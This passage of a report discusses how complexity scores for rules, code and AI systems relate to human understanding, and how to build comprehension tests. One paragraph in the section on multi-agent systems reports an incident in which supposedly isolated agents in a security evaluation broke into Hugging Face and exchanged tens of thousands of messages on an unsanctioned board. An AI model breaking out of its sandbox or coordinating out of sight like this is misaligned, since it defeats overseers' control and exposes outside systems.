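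A single requirement for overall accuracy can make a complex model look simple. If 8 percent of claims score 70 or above, a tree with no questions that always predicts a score below 70 is right 92 percent of the time. With a requirement of 90 percent, the analyst would conclude that the vendor's model is as simple as a model can be. Separate accuracy targets for claims that score 70 or above and claims that score below 70 would be better. Even then, the remaining errors may fall mostly on one group, such as people who have just left a shelter, and a caseworker who had learned the simple tree would repeatedly be wrong about them.

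The result also depends on the kind of simple model used. A rule that adds rent and debts and compares the sum with a limit is one short formula, but a decision tree needs many questions to approximate it because each question tests only one of the two amounts.

### How far a change can travel

*Bridging Requirements and Architecture* applies McCabe's formula to state diagrams, in which the nodes are the states something can be in and the edges are the moves between them. The same method works for a claim at the rent-support office. Before the AI score, a claim had four possible states (submitted, paid, refused and under appeal) and five possible moves between them, so V = 5 − 4 + 2 = 3. The AI adds two states, "scored" and "under review", and brings the number of moves to nine, so V rises to 9 − 6 + 2 = 5. This version counts the new review stage but still doesn't measure anything about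 the model.

A diagram of the office's components can also show what else a change might affect. *Propagation cost* is the share of component pairs in which a change to one component can reach the other, directly or through components in between. Each component counts as reaching itself, and each direction counts separately, so four components make 4 × 4 = 16 pairs.

Suppose the online form passes its data to the program, which passes them to the AI model, which sends its score to the review desk. Counting the component where the change is made, a change to the form can affect all four components, a change to the program three, a change to the model two, and a change at the review desk one. The total is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 of 16 possible pairs, or 62.5 percent. The blank address history that delayed the woman from the shelter affected the review desk through this chain.

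The office then adds extra questions to the form for anyone whose last claim went to review. This link from the review desk back to the form completes a circle, so every component can reach every other and the propagation cost is 16 of 16, or 100 percent. The link might take one more condition in the code.

McCabe's software already produced a table of which blocks of code could reach which others. Propagation cost applies the same idea to whole components, and the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the system. If the form and the program count as one component, the original chain has three components and scores 6 of 9, or 67 percent. If the analyst divides the same chain into ten components, it scores 55 of 100, or 55 percent. Comparisons between two years or two offices therefore require the same level of detail in both. The measure also gives the same weight to a remote possibility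 as to a daily occurrence, and once it reaches 100 percent, further links don't change it.

### Whether AI writes more complex code

In the largest direct comparison, AI wrote simpler code than people. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C. They gave three AI models the description and first line of each function and had the models write the rest. The AI functions were about half as long and had fewer branches, as measured by cyclomatic complexity. The average was 4.02 for people and 2.47 for AI in Python, 3.68 and 2.22 in Java, and 5.97 and 3.29 in C.

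AI code was also more repetitive. The researchers replaced all names with placeholders, then measured how hard each symbol was to predict from those before it. This measure is related to the word entropy used for laws. Human Python code came to about 0.95 bits per symbol, and AI code to between 0.75 and 0.82.

Improta and colleagues think the AI code scored lower because the models left out things such as error handling, unusual cases and input checks, so they do not conclude that it is better. An AI-written version of the rent program would likewise get a lower complexity score if it omitted the shelter exemption. Most of the models are also several years old, and their scores varied widely. In C, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B averaged 4.68, fairly close to the human figure, while DeepSeek-Coder averaged 1.99.

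AI-written and human-written code differ much less in actual use. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched public projects for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched 36,855 pieces of probably AI-written code with human code from the same projects, written before AI code first appeared there. Differences in structure were small, perhaps because developers edit the AI's output. The matching probably also reduced them, because the team looked for human code within 20 percent of the length of the AI code. This removes the difference in length that Improta and colleagues found, and much of the difference in branching that comes with it.

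Studies of whole projects suggest the opposite. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It tracked each project's total Cognitive Complexity monthly and estimated what that total would have been without Cursor. Adoption raised the total by 41.6 percent. In a second model, which accounted for changes in each project's size and pace, the increase was about 9 percent, and growth in the amount of code explained most of the variation.

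AI can lower the average complexity of a program's functions while raising the program's total complexity. If a program has 100 functions with a complexity score of 4 each, its total is 400. Adding 100 AI-written functions that score 2.5 each lowers the average to 3.25 but raises the total to 650. The lower average helps a programmer who has to change one function, but one who has to trace a wrong payment through the whole program may have much more code to search.

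*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a similar method to study coding agents, which can write and submit entire changes by themselves. Cognitive Complexity rose by 35 percent in 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI tools and by 43 percent in 117 projects that had already used AI editors. The number of commits (saved changes) rose by 36 percent in the first group but hardly at all in the second. The 43 percent figure is less reliable because complexity in those projects was already significantly higher than expected two months before they adopted agents.

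How a team sets up its AI agents may affect how complex its software becomes. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the same data. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 27 percent in those with shared files of instructions for the AI, such as coding conventions, and by 53 percent in those without. The researchers acknowledge that teams that write these files may simply be more careful in general. In a separate sample of company projects, 73.8 percent of such files never changed after someone added them, so constant fine-tuning of the instructions is less likely to explain the gap.

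These studies measured code, so they don't show how well the developers understood what the AI had added. He and colleagues also note that the metrics were designed for human-written code and may not suit AI-written code.

### Systems of several AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending a message to another agent. Developers often divide a job among several agents, and how they divide it can affect the complexity of the result. In *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Ashrafi (2026) tested six arrangements of agents on 164 short programming problems, running each arrangement with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The arrangements ranged from a single model call to a team of four agents: an analyst, a coder, a tester and a debugger.

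The arrangements of agents fell into two groups, and one group's code was 50 to 130 percent more complex than the other's without being more accurate. Adding an analyst to plan the work made the code more complex. Adding a debugger that ran the code and repaired it brought complexity back down, but adding a tester that only read and criticised the code raised it again. The problems were small and the models are old, so the percentages may not apply to an office's software. The experiment still shows that the same model can write code of very different complexity depending on which other agents work with it.

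*AgentConductor* (2026) scores a network of agents by combining the number of calls to agents, the density of the links between them and the number of steps in the chain, each scaled to a value between 0 and 1. The score is designed to help keep down running costs and waiting times, so a low score means a system is cheap and fast, but it may not be easy for people to follow.

The network may also be different each time. In *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model designs a new network for every problem. The networks averaged 3.07 nodes for an arithmetic puzzle and 4.82 for a planning puzzle, and those for the planning puzzle ranged from two to nine nodes. The survey *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that some newer systems rearrange their agents while they work. A single score taken from the design documents would mean little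 for such systems, so a researcher would have to report the spread of scores over many runs.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) measures an agent's runs directly by counting its actions, the steps between them and how often it repeats something. In one example, an agent took 13 actions with one language model and 9 with another. More actions are not necessarily worse, since stronger models looked at more parts of the code before changing anything.

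Agents can also form links that nobody designed. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) warns that agents sharing infrastructure can act in ways that tests of single agents do not reveal. Its extreme case is a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. An analyst working from the intended design, in which each agent could reach only itself, would have calculated a propagation cost of 1 in 1,200, or less than 0.1 percent. If all the agents could read and write on the board, the actual figure was 100 percent.

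### What the scores miss in a working office

When the vendor retrains the scoring model, different claims may start going to review, but the rent program's cyclomatic complexity stays at 6, and the number of parameters and the propagation cost may not change either. Switching models also changed the output in a study by Improta and colleagues, where a second OpenAI model wrote longer functions than the first from the same 2,000 task descriptions. The office could detect a change in its own system by running a fixed set of 1,000 old claims through the model after every update and counting how many cross the threshold of 70 in either direction.

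Staff also develop practices that appear in neither the rules nor the code. Caseworkers might find that a claim passes without review if they type "shelter" into the blank address field, and teach this to new colleagues. The office would probably work better as a result, but no metric computed from the rule book or the program would capture the practice, or its loss when those caseworkers left.

McCabe's formula doesn't measure staff discretion, just as it doesn't measure the AI model. "The reviewer approves the claim" counts as one condition, just like "the score is 70 or above", even if six reviewers would each treat the same claim differently. The setting can also affect AI agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that the time people took to accept or reject proposed code changes varied more from project to project when agents had written the changes than when people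 had (a variance ratio of 1.76). A score for the agent alone would leave out whatever made the projects differ.

Records of finished claims can fill part of the gap. The office could list the steps each claim went through last year, then count the different sequences and how often each occurred. If the design allows a dozen sequences and the records contain ninety, staff or software must be doing things the design leaves out. The count would still miss anything staff settle by telephone and never write down.

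## How well complexity scores predict what people understand

If a complexity score can stand in for comprehensibility, people should understand high-scoring things less well than low-scoring ones. Researchers have tested this on contracts, computer code, simple rules, and algorithms that rank social media posts. The link is fairly clear for some features of legal writing, much weaker for code metrics, and can be absent for AI models.

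### Testing a score against people

Suppose the rent-support office wants to know whether the Flesch-Kincaid grade of its rules predicts how well claimants understand them. It picks 45 rules with a wide range of grades and writes questions with known answers about each. It then tests 60 claimants on 30 of the rules, plots each rule's share of correct answers against its grade, and fits a line. The line might predict that claimants will answer 80 percent of the questions correctly for a rule at grade 10 and 60 percent for a rule at grade 20.

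The office still has to check the line against the 15 rules it held back, using answers from claimants who did not take the first test. It predicts the share of correct answers for each of these rules from the grade alone, then compares its errors with those it would have made by predicting the same average for every rule. If its errors are no smaller, the grade doesn't help predict how well claimants understand a rule.

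The office should test a complexity score on new rules, because anyone who tries enough metrics will find some that fit by luck. Of 121 metrics unrelated to understanding, about six would pass the usual 5 percent significance test. It should also test the score on new people, since a score that predicts law students' mistakes may not predict tenants' mistakes. Finally, it should check that the score predicts better than a word count, which is easy to compute.

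A grade can correlate fairly well with the difficulty of rules and still rank many pairs of rules wrongly. If grade and difficulty both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the higher-graded of two randomly chosen rules will be the harder one about 67 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, that falls to only 53 percent.

A correlation also can't show that long sentences cause readers' mistakes, because rules with long sentences may deal with harder subjects. To find out, researchers have to write the same rule once in long sentences and once in short ones, and give each version to different readers.

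### Contracts in legalese and in plain English

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, used this approach to find out whether contracts are hard to read because they rely on concepts that only lawyers know or because lawyers write them badly. The team first compared contracts with other kinds of text, such as newspaper articles, film scripts and academic papers. According to MIT News, the contracts came to about 3.5 million words. *Understanding Lawyers*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, reports that the contracts contained 2.5 times as much centre-embedding as the other texts and four times as much passive voice.

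*Centre-embedding* means placing one clause in the middle of another, so that words that belong together end up far apart. The rent-support office could write its income rule in either of these ways:

- A household whose income, averaged over the three months before the claim, is below the limit qualifies for support.
- A household qualifies for support if its income is below the limit. The office averages income over the three months before the claim.

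In the first version, 14 words separate "household" from "qualifies", so the reader has to remember the subject until the verb. The second version is easier because it has no such gap, but a word count would rank it as more complex because it is longer (23 words against 19). A readability formula would rank the two correctly, but only because the first version happens to be one long sentence.

Martínez and colleagues wrote short passages on standard contract matters such as liability and jurisdiction, each in a legalese version and a plain version with the same content. About 100 people read six passages, three in each style, and answered questions about them. They remembered and understood less of the legalese. Across two experiments with 184 people in total, centre-embedding damaged recall more than the other features did. Replacing rare words with common ones helped, MIT News reports,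 but passive voice and unusual capitalisation did no measurable harm. A metric that counted passive verbs would therefore identify contracts correctly without measuring what makes them hard to read.

*What did I sign?*, an earlier paper from the same research group, tested whether legalese hurts weak readers more than strong ones. People with more language experience understood more overall, but the experiment showed no sign that legalese reduced their understanding any less. This suggests that the same feature makes text harder to understand across reading levels, which is useful for anyone who wants a single metric for a mixed public.

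Lawyers know the concepts, so testing them can help separate the two explanations. In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), the same three researchers tested 105 US attorneys, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. Gizmodo reports that the attorneys scored 45 percent on recall of legalese, compared with 38 percent for people without legal training, and over 50 percent on recall of the plain version. Plain drafting therefore raised the attorneys' score by at least five points, not much less than their seven-point lead over people without legal training. Legal knowledge helps, but the writing still affects how much attorneys recall.

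In a second experiment, about 100 other lawyers rated contracts in both styles. They judged the plain ones to be just as enforceable, of better quality and more likely to win a client's signature, though no court tested these opinions. *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a post on a blog about contract drafting, argues that flaws in the study's design make it misleading. The same blog dismissed the 2022 paper in *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don't Already Know*. Contract drafters may well have known that contracts are badly written, but it was less obvious, and important for anyone building a metric, that embedded clauses would cause much of the difficulty in understanding them and passive verbs hardly any.

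The experiments are a limited test of complexity scores. The passages were short, whereas much of the trouble with a real statute comes from finding the right provision and following its references. Recall also matters less to a claimant who has the refusal letter in front of her. And the researchers compared two versions of the same content, so their results don't show that a score can rank a tax law against a housing law.

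Software can at least count embedding in a large body of law. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (Martínez, 2024) compared every law that Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 with texts from four other genres. The laws contained far more of the difficult structures throughout the period, despite decades of official efforts to simplify them. Martínez also found that people asked to write official laws used more convoluted language than people who wrote unofficial legal texts about equally complex matters. Some of a law's complexity therefore comes from its style, and a drafter could remove it without changing anyone's rights.

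### Why studies of code metrics disagree

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tested 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, measures of the documentation and facts about the developers. In the study, 63 developers read Java methods (short named blocks of code) from real projects, which produced 444 evaluations. Developers said whether they understood each method and, if they said yes, answered questions about it. The researchers also recorded how long they took.

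None of the 121 metrics captured how well developers understood the code. Combining several metrics in a statistical model gave somewhat better predictions, but the researchers still considered them far too poor for practical use.

A year later, in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about Cognitive Complexity. This is the score that penalises nesting, and Campbell had claimed that it tracks mental effort. The three researchers searched for earlier experiments with usable data and combined the results in a meta-analysis, which covered about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People took longer to understand code with higher scores, and they rated it as harder. The results were mixed for correct answers and for physical signs of effort such as brain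 activity.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Scalabrino and colleagues asked whether any metric predicts understanding well enough to use, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues looked for a consistent correlation of any size. A correlation of 0.2 could be consistent but would be too weak to use. The amount of data also matters. The meta-analysis averaged 56 evaluations per piece of code, which evens out much of the difference between fast and slow programmers. Scalabrino and colleagues had 63 developers and 444 evaluations, so one unusually good reader could change the result for a method considerably.

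Another part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure understanding. A programmer who meets four nested "if" statements can slow down and still get the answer right, so her time goes up but her score doesn't change. This can't be the full explanation, because Scalabrino and colleagues measured time too, but it fits the mixed results for correct answers in the meta-analysis. It also means that a deadline changes what the metric predicts. If the rent-support office's programmer has an afternoon to find a wrong payment, the extra reading time may make her miss the error, but it may not if she has a week.

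A similar gap between ratings and answers appeared in ordinary prose. *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* compared original texts with versions simplified in the editor. Readers rated the simplified texts as easier (2.55 against 2.28 on a four-point scale), but their answers to most questions hardly changed. Correct answers to one multiple-choice question rose from 37 to 57 percent. Answers to one true/false question also seemed to improve, from 52 to 78 percent correct, but the people given the simplified text had been ahead on that question by the same 26 points before reading, so the simpler wording probably didn't cause the difference. Someone who validated a metric against ratings alone would have counted the simplification as a clear success.

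### The cost of following a rule

Economists have measured the complexity of rules by how much effort they take to follow. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (2020), Oprea started from a theory that describes each rule as an *automaton*, an imaginary machine that switches between states depending on the input it receives. The more a person has to remember while following a rule, the more states the machine needs.

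A clerk who must refuse every claim above the income limit doesn't need to remember earlier claims, so one state is enough. A clerk who must send every third claim to a colleague needs three states, one for each position in the count. In a program, either rule may take a single "if" statement and add one point to cyclomatic complexity.

Oprea paid people to carry out a series of such rules, then measured how much they would give up to avoid doing so again. Many gave up substantial amounts. People gave up more to avoid rules with more states and more moves between states, so features of the rule itself predicted the burden. But the burden also depended on how much experience people had with a rule, how the instructions presented it, and whether they followed it in their heads or physically.

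A single score for the rule would therefore be wrong for many of the people who use it. The "every third claim" rule should be much less of a burden for a clerk who keeps a tally on paper, and perhaps for one who has applied it for a year. The amount people pay to avoid a rule is also different from how well they understand it, because anyone can understand "every third claim" at once and still find it tiresome after a few hours.

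### Predicting what an algorithm will do

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose three criteria for deciding whether people can predict what an algorithm will do. They base the criteria on the steps people follow to form a mental model: noticing what a system responds to, combining this into one picture, and using the picture to predict.

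- An algorithm is *available* if the concept behind it comes to mind easily in that setting. People expect a social media feed to use likes, but not commas.
- It is *compact* if its behaviour amounts to one familiar concept. Several numbers can still form one concept if people already think of them together, as many do with "engagement".
- It is *aligned* if it applies the concept the way the person would. A model that rates politeness is poorly aligned with someone who has a different idea of what is polite.

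According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three criteria, however complicated it is inside. Whether it meets them also depends on the audience, since a cluster of symptoms may be a single concept to a doctor but a long list to her patient.

To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues built 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from Twitter/X. They built at least two algorithms for each combination of met and unmet criteria.

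| The algorithm ranks posts by | How it works | Criterion it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Reads one number | None |
| Writing quality | A large language model, GPT-4o, rates each post | None |
| Commas as a share of punctuation | Counts characters | Available |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Does simple arithmetic | Compact |
| Most likes, with some posts' ranks swapped at random | Reads one number and adds noise | Aligned |

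The 1,250 participants were adults in the United States. Each saw only one algorithm, with about 50 people per algorithm. They spent at least a minute studying a feed in which six posts that the algorithm ranked high appeared above six that it ranked low, and they could add more posts. They received no description of the algorithm. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They completed ten practice pairs with feedback, then 30 test pairs without it. Guessing would get about 50 percent of the test pairs right.

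People predicted 85 percent of the pairs correctly when the algorithm met all three criteria, and 54 percent on average when it missed at least one. The lowest result among the five algorithms that met all the criteria was 79.6 percent, and the highest among the other twenty was 61.6 percent. People could predict a language model's ratings of writing quality far better than they could predict the results of a formula with three visible numbers. Any metric based on the algorithms' size or code would have wrongly ranked the formula as easier to predict.

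#### Checking the statistics

The paper's statistical model estimates the odds of a correct prediction from the three criteria and their combinations. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 85 percent correct means odds of 5.7 to 1. The paper reports an odds ratio of 6.2 for meeting all the criteria compared with meeting none. But this number comes only from the three-way interaction, the extra effect of having all three together beyond what the single criteria and pairs contribute. The full comparison needs every coefficient:

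0.044 + 0.177 + 0.394 + 0.166 − 0.233 − 0.182 + 1.826 = 2.192

The coefficients are logarithms, so the odds ratio is e to the power 2.192, or about 9, which is larger than the paper states. Neither this ratio nor the paper's can be calculated from 85 and 54 percent, because the 54 percent covers all algorithms that miss at least one criterion.

None of the other coefficients was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that single criteria have no effect. Alignment without the other two criteria could multiply the odds of a correct prediction by anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval; the coefficient's standard error is 0.257).

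The model also accounts for differences between participants but not for differences between algorithms of the same type. Its significance test is therefore weak evidence about algorithms outside the experiment, which a validated theory has to cover. The gap between the two groups is more convincing. If all 25 algorithms were equally predictable and their ranking were random, those five would have a 1 in 53,130 chance of taking the top five places.

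#### Right answers from wrong mental models

Popowski and colleagues also asked participants how they thought the algorithm worked. Participants whose explanation was completely right predicted 97.5 percent of the pairs correctly, while those whose explanation was completely wrong predicted 55 percent. People who found the right concept could nearly always apply it, so most of the difficulty lay in finding it. When the algorithm did not use engagement (likes, replies and so on), 44 percent of participants still believed it did.

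Of the people who gave a highly or completely accurate account, 125 had seen one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria, and only eight had seen one of the others. The paper reports that those 125 were 61 percent of the participants who saw the five algorithms, but with about 50 people per algorithm, they would be about 50 percent.

A good prediction score didn't always mean an accurate mental model. One participant predicted 87 percent of the pairs correctly by putting the post with fewer words first, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Her rule worked because short posts happened to do well in that set. In an earlier round of the research, the team showed that it could lower people's accuracy by choosing posts without such coincidences. A caseworker at the rent-support office could rely on a similar shortcut for years and then fail when a different kind of claimant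 began to apply.

#### How far the result carries

The experiment covered one domain, and only political posts within it. This probably made concepts such as toxicity easier to spot, because the posts differed less in other ways. None of the algorithms was personalised, few resembled those on real platforms, and each participant had one short session with an algorithm that never changed. Every test pair combined a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. People would presumably do worse on two posts from the middle. A caseworker's hardest claims would also be in the middle, close to the threshold of 70.

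The researchers also decided themselves which criteria each algorithm met. In the earlier round, people had predicted an algorithm based on the ratio of likes to views better than expected under the theory, apparently because other patterns in the posts gave the same answers. The team dropped that algorithm from the final study, partly for this reason and partly because its two-part formula was hard to classify as compact or not compact. That may have been justified, but many real systems are equally hard to classify, and the theory makes no clear prediction about them.

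The appendix suggests ways to replace these judgements with measurements. For availability, researchers could ask people to list what an algorithm might be using and count how often the right concept appears. For alignment, they could compare the algorithm's output with people's own ratings. Compactness could be computed as the length of the shortest description of what the algorithm is meant to do. The first two measures require data from people, so they are closer to a small comprehension test than to a complexity metric.

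Caseworkers in the rent-support office might predict the AI score well if it depended mostly on a single idea they already use, such as "unstable address". The blank address field that held up the woman from the shelter would probably fail on availability, because few people expect an empty box to count against a claim. Even caseworkers who predict the score well may be unable to find its errors, since, as Popowski and colleagues point out, that often requires knowing how the algorithm works internally.

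### Using scores to choose what to test

A weak predictor can still save work. Suppose the office has 200 rules and can test claimants on only 20. It could count the embedded clauses in every rule, then test the ten highest-scoring rules and ten of the others. If claimants find the ten highest-scoring rules harder, the office has some evidence that the count predicts difficulty for its own claimants. The other ten could catch rules such as "income means net income", which would score low on any text metric but could still mislead half the applicants.

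Scores can also guide rewriting. The contract experiments give drafters good reason to split up embedded clauses wherever software finds them, without first testing each rule. A rise in the Cognitive Complexity of the office's program is a reason to allow more time for changes. For the AI model, the office would do better to skip the metrics and have caseworkers predict which of a few dozen past claims scored 70 or above.

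A complexity score alone can't show how much anyone understands. For example, a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12 doesn't correspond to any particular share of tenants who can work out their payment. The office would have to test tenants to find that share.

This limits how far researchers can use the complexity of legislation as a stand-in for how well people understand it, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. The contract experiments support using it for one kind of bad writing, but they compared versions of a text at a single time. None of these studies tested whether readers' understanding fell as a body of law grew more complex. The link between complexity and understanding might also hold for human drafting but not for AI drafting. A language model could write every rule in short sentences without embedded clauses and still spread one condition over six of them. The complexity score would improve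 even though tenants found it harder to work out whether they qualify, so researchers would have to test the score again on AI-drafted rules.

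## How to build a comprehension test

To find out what share of tenants can work out their payment, the rent-support office has to write questions, choose people to answer them and decide beforehand what result would be good enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires drug companies to do the same for the labels of nonprescription medicines. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), explains how. Most of its steps would suit a benefit office, because a claimant reading a leaflet, like a buyer in a pharmacy, has to decide whether something is meant for them without an expert at hand.

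### Deciding what people need to know

The tester first names the group and its task, because claimants who are deciding whether to apply need a different test from caseworkers who check decisions. The tester then lists what the group has to know for that task. For drug labels, the FDA calls these items communication objectives and wants companies to set them before the study begins. The primary objectives are the messages that matter most for the buyer's health, such as the dose or a warning. The company doesn't have to test everything on the label.

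For claimants at the rent-support office, a mistake about eligibility can cost up to $400 a month, while a small mistake about the amount costs almost nothing because the office calculates it. The test would therefore mainly check whether people can judge if a household qualifies and recognise a wrong refusal. Caseworkers would also need to know which claims go to review. The office can check its list of what to test against last year's appeals and complaints, which show what people got wrong.

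Two experienced staff members should then answer every draft question separately. If they disagree, the question may be badly worded, or the rule itself may be unclear. If the rule is unclear, the office can't fairly mark anyone wrong on that question.

### Six kinds of question

A test for caseworkers could include all six of these tasks:

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | Over how many months does the office average income? | Three |
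| Predict a decision | A couple has lived in the city for two years, earned $1,800, $2,100 and $2,400 over the last three months and pays $1,000 in rent. How much will the office pay? | $370 a month |
| Say what change would alter it | The office refused a couple only because their income averaged $2,500. How much less would they have had to earn last month to qualify? | Just over $300, which brings the average below $2,400 |
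| Explain a reason | Why does the office average three months of income instead of using the latest month? | So that one unusually good or bad month doesn't decide the claim |
| Find a planted error | Here are five finished claims. Which decisions, if any, are wrong? | The refusal of a woman who left a shelter two months ago, on the ground that she hadn't lived in the city for six months |
| Revise a rule | The city wants to exempt people leaving hospital from the residence condition. What has to change? | The exemption in the rule book, the program, and the way the AI model treats their blank address fields |

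Recall questions are quick to write and mark, but someone who remembers "three months" may still be unable to calculate the average. The FDA recommends questions that make people apply the label, such as how many teaspoons of a medicine to give an eight-year-old who weighs 52 pounds.

When an AI model makes the decision, researchers call the second task *forward simulation*. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines it as estimating the model's prediction from the facts of a case and any accompanying explanation. The third task is *counterfactual simulation*, in which a person changes one fact so that the model gives a different result. For questions about the AI score, the office can get the answer key by running the claims through the vendor's model.

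As the experiment with social media feeds showed, correct predictions don't prove that someone knows the rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The classification depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Shading showed people where to look, but it was more accurate for some participants than for others. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then were tested on 20 more without it. Of the 51 people with fully accurate shading, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 right, but only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern.

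Luck can't explain this. Someone who guesses between two answers has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting 16 or more out of 20, so 51 guessers would produce 0.3 such scores on average. Baer and colleagues suggest that some people had learned to use the shading without understanding the rule, and that others may have understood it but been unable to explain it. The second problem can affect any question that asks for an explanation. A caseworker may apply the three-month average sensibly for years and still write a poor answer about its purpose, while a colleague who writes well may repeat a sentence from the training manual.

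Counterfactual questions are usually harder than predictions. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025), 271 people learned how a program recommends restaurants to a group of friends. They predicted the recommendation correctly about 76 percent of the time, but answered only 53 percent of the counterfactual questions correctly. Each counterfactual question also took them almost two minutes, against less than one for a prediction, probably because it required several predictions in a row. A wrong answer may therefore reflect tiredness or poor arithmetic. Counterfactual questions are still worth asking, because a claimant who has been refused needs to know what would change the decision.

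Asking people to find planted errors comes closest to the work of overseeing a system. The tester needs to know for certain where the errors are, which is difficult with an AI model. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes one solution. The researchers trained one model on incomplete data and another on the full data, then treated the places where the two differed most as the first model's errors. Participants had to pick the right place from six options. This tests whether people recognise that particular model's weaknesses, for which general knowledge of the subject is not enough.

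The tester should also count false alarms, since a caseworker who marks all five claims as wrong will find the bad one. A good result shows that people can find errors when told to look, but not that they would notice one in routine work, where only one decision in two hundred may be wrong.

Revising a rule requires people to foresee consequences that nobody has pointed out to them, such as the effect of a blank address field on the AI score. Many different revisions could be acceptable, so the office could score each one by applying it to 20 invented claims and counting how many get the result the city intended. However, a caseworker who understands the system well may still score poorly because they are bad at drafting.

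### Recognising an answer and producing one

Any of the six tasks except revision can be made multiple choice, which usually makes the task easier. A caseworker who has never thought about the three-month average may still pick "so that one unusual month doesn't decide the claim" because the other options look silly. To write that answer herself, she has to recall the idea and put it into words. The FDA recommends only limited use of multiple choice for this reason, and considers answers people produce themselves to be more reliable evidence of comprehension.

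The FDA's guidance shows how answer options can mislead the tester. If "talk to a doctor" is on the list, people who have no idea may choose it because it sounds responsible. "Ask a supervisor" would have the same effect in a test for caseworkers. An "I don't know" option lets people admit they don't know. For questions with two possible answers, the FDA wants the interviewer to ask "Why did you say that?", because half of all guesses would be right by chance.

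One question can also give away the answer to another. The counterfactual question in the table mentions that income is an average, so it would have to come after any question that tests whether people know this.

### Scoring

Written answers need a *rubric*, a list of what earns points. For the question about averaging, the office might give two points for saying averaging stops one unusual month from deciding the claim, one point for saying it is fairer to people with irregular earnings, and none for "because the rules say so". Two people should score the same answers separately, without knowing who wrote them.

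The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of answers to which they gave the same score, but some agreement happens by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In Baer and colleagues' study, two coders sorted 200 descriptions of the rule and agreed on 173, or 86.5 percent. They settled the other 27 by discussion. Most descriptions were wrong, so coders who assigned the categories at random, but as often as these two did, would have agreed on about 47 percent (inferred from the published kappa). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.865 − 0.47) ÷ (1 − 0.47), or about 0.745. It takes less work to have two people score a tenth of the answers and one person score the rest, as *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* did. If kappa is low, the rubric probably needs clearer examples.

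Multiple-choice scores need a different correction, for lucky guesses. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question, the corrected score is:

Corrected score = R − W ÷ (k − 1)

Suppose a caseworker answers 20 questions with four options each and gets 14 right and 6 wrong. Her score, corrected for guessing, is 14 − 6/3 = 12, or 60 percent. This is because someone who knew 12 answers and guessed the other 8 would, on average, guess 2 right and 6 wrong. Blank answers and "I don't know" count as neither right nor wrong.

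Correcting for guessing can change how scores compare. In the restaurant experiment, people were right 86 percent of the time when they judged whether a recommendation was correct and 76 percent of the time when they made predictions. The first kind of question had two possible answers and the second had at least four, so the first was easier to guess. After correction, the scores are about 71 percent and at least 68 percent, so most of the difference disappears. Waterschoot and colleagues argue for analysing each type of question separately instead of relying on a single total.

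The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. Someone who can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so the formula will give her too much credit. It also corrects only for average luck. A person who guesses on all 20 questions has about a 10 percent chance of getting eight or more right, which leaves a corrected score of at least 20 percent. If everybody answers every question, the correction changes who reaches a fixed pass mark but not how people rank.

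### Piloting

A pilot with 15 or 20 people from the target group will reveal most of the bad questions. The tester can ask them to think aloud, and can record what they say when they answer a question wrong. The FDA wants companies to collect these explanations in the main study too, because they show which part of the label to change.

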